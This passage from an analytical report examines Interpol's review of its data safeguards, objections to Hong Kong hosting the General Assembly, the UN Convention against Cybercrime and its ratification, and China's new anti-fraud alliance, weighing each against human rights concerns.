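Interpol is still revising these safeguards. In 2025 the Assembly amended six articles of the commission's statute and asked the committee that reviews the data rules to propose further changes. In July 2026 that committee invited civil society groups to contribute to a review of the statute, as INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026) records. This is a good sign, since groups that defend exiles see mistakes that never reach the secretariat. The most useful changes would be to speed up decisions and require members to confirm that they have deleted their own copies.

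The safeguards matter for fighting fraud as well as for protecting human rights. A judge who has seen several abusive notices will examine the next one more sceptically, even if it concerns the head of a scam centre, so governments that misuse the system slow it down for everyone else.

### Hong Kong as host

Members chose Hong Kong as host in a 2024 vote, along with Doha for 2027 and Seoul for 2029. The main objection to Hong Kong is that Interpol bans political cases, while the city's police, who hosted the organisation, openly pursue exiled critics for their political activity. Between July 2023 and July 2025, the police offered rewards of up to HK$1 million each for information on more than 30 activists abroad, over alleged national security offences such as inciting secession.

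Hosting also brings prestige. 奚 and 肖 quote a local legislator who said the Assembly's presence showed international recognition of Hong Kong's safety and rule of law. A critic of the national security law would object to that message, regardless of what the delegates thought of the city.

China's history with Interpol adds to the unease. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister, was Interpol's president when he disappeared on a trip to China in 2018. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. His wife says the case was political. Wang Yong of China has been Interpol's vice-president for Asia since 2025.

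None of this gives Hong Kong control over notices. The host provides the venue and security, the secretariat checks requests in Lyon, and a Red Notice for an activist would have to pass the same Article 3 test. Hong Kong's police also have relevant expertise, as well as the phishing software that Interpol uses. The objection is a strong argument about whom Interpol honours, but it is not evidence that the location influenced the AI resolution.

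### The UN cybercrime convention

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime would require the countries that join it to criminalize hacking and computer-related fraud, and to help each other collect electronic evidence. States negotiated it for more than five years, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024 (United Nations, *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*, 2024).

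The convention avoids the problem of defining AI-enabled crime. A fraudster who steals money through a computer system commits the same offence whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. Police would not have to prove that AI was involved before asking another country for help, which matters because they often cannot tell whether it was.

It could also speed up the last step in the Madrid example, the formal request to freeze the flat. Interpol's 2025 resolution supporting the convention lists the articles that recognise the organisation's role. These articles let countries send extradition and legal assistance requests through Interpol, and refer to its networks in connection with a system of round-the-clock contact points. The resolution asks members to encourage their governments to sign and ratify the convention, though this request is subject to national laws and procedures.

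The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. Signatures do not count toward the 40, because a country normally needs its parliament or government to approve a treaty before it is bound. UNODC, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, says the convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and remains open until 31 December 2026. In May 2026 UNODC described its entry into force as still to come. The European Parliament has since voted 497 to 91, with 46 abstentions, to consent to the EU joining, according to its *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

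That is far more opposition than Interpol's resolutions meet, partly because a binding treaty has more serious consequences. Human rights groups object that governments can use the treaty to request electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler. A state can refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, but this protects people only when that state looks closely and is willing to offend the one that sent the request.

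### The Chinese-led alliance

On 10 September 2026 China launched its own international alliance against telecom and online fraud (国际打击电信网络诈骗联盟). 奚 and 肖 present it as part of China's wider police cooperation, which includes bringing the leaders of gambling and fraud gangs back from abroad to face trial. China has strong reasons to organise it, since gangs in Southeast Asia have defrauded Chinese citizens and trafficked them into scam centres.

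A smaller group can act faster than Interpol because it doesn't have to find wording that 196 countries accept. Hong Kong already takes part in one, Frontier+, whose 13 jurisdictions share intelligence and intercept payments in real time. China's alliance could work in a similar way or become mainly a forum for meetings. Xinhua's account does not describe its powers or results, and the alliance is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge.

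The alliance could support the AI resolution if its members carry out joint raids and also record what they learn in Interpol's databases. It could weaken Interpol if members send their best information only to each other, since police forces outside the alliance would then see less. People accused by members would also need somewhere to complain. Requests sent directly between two police forces don't go through Interpol's check for political cases, and Interpol's commission cannot delete data that Interpol never held.
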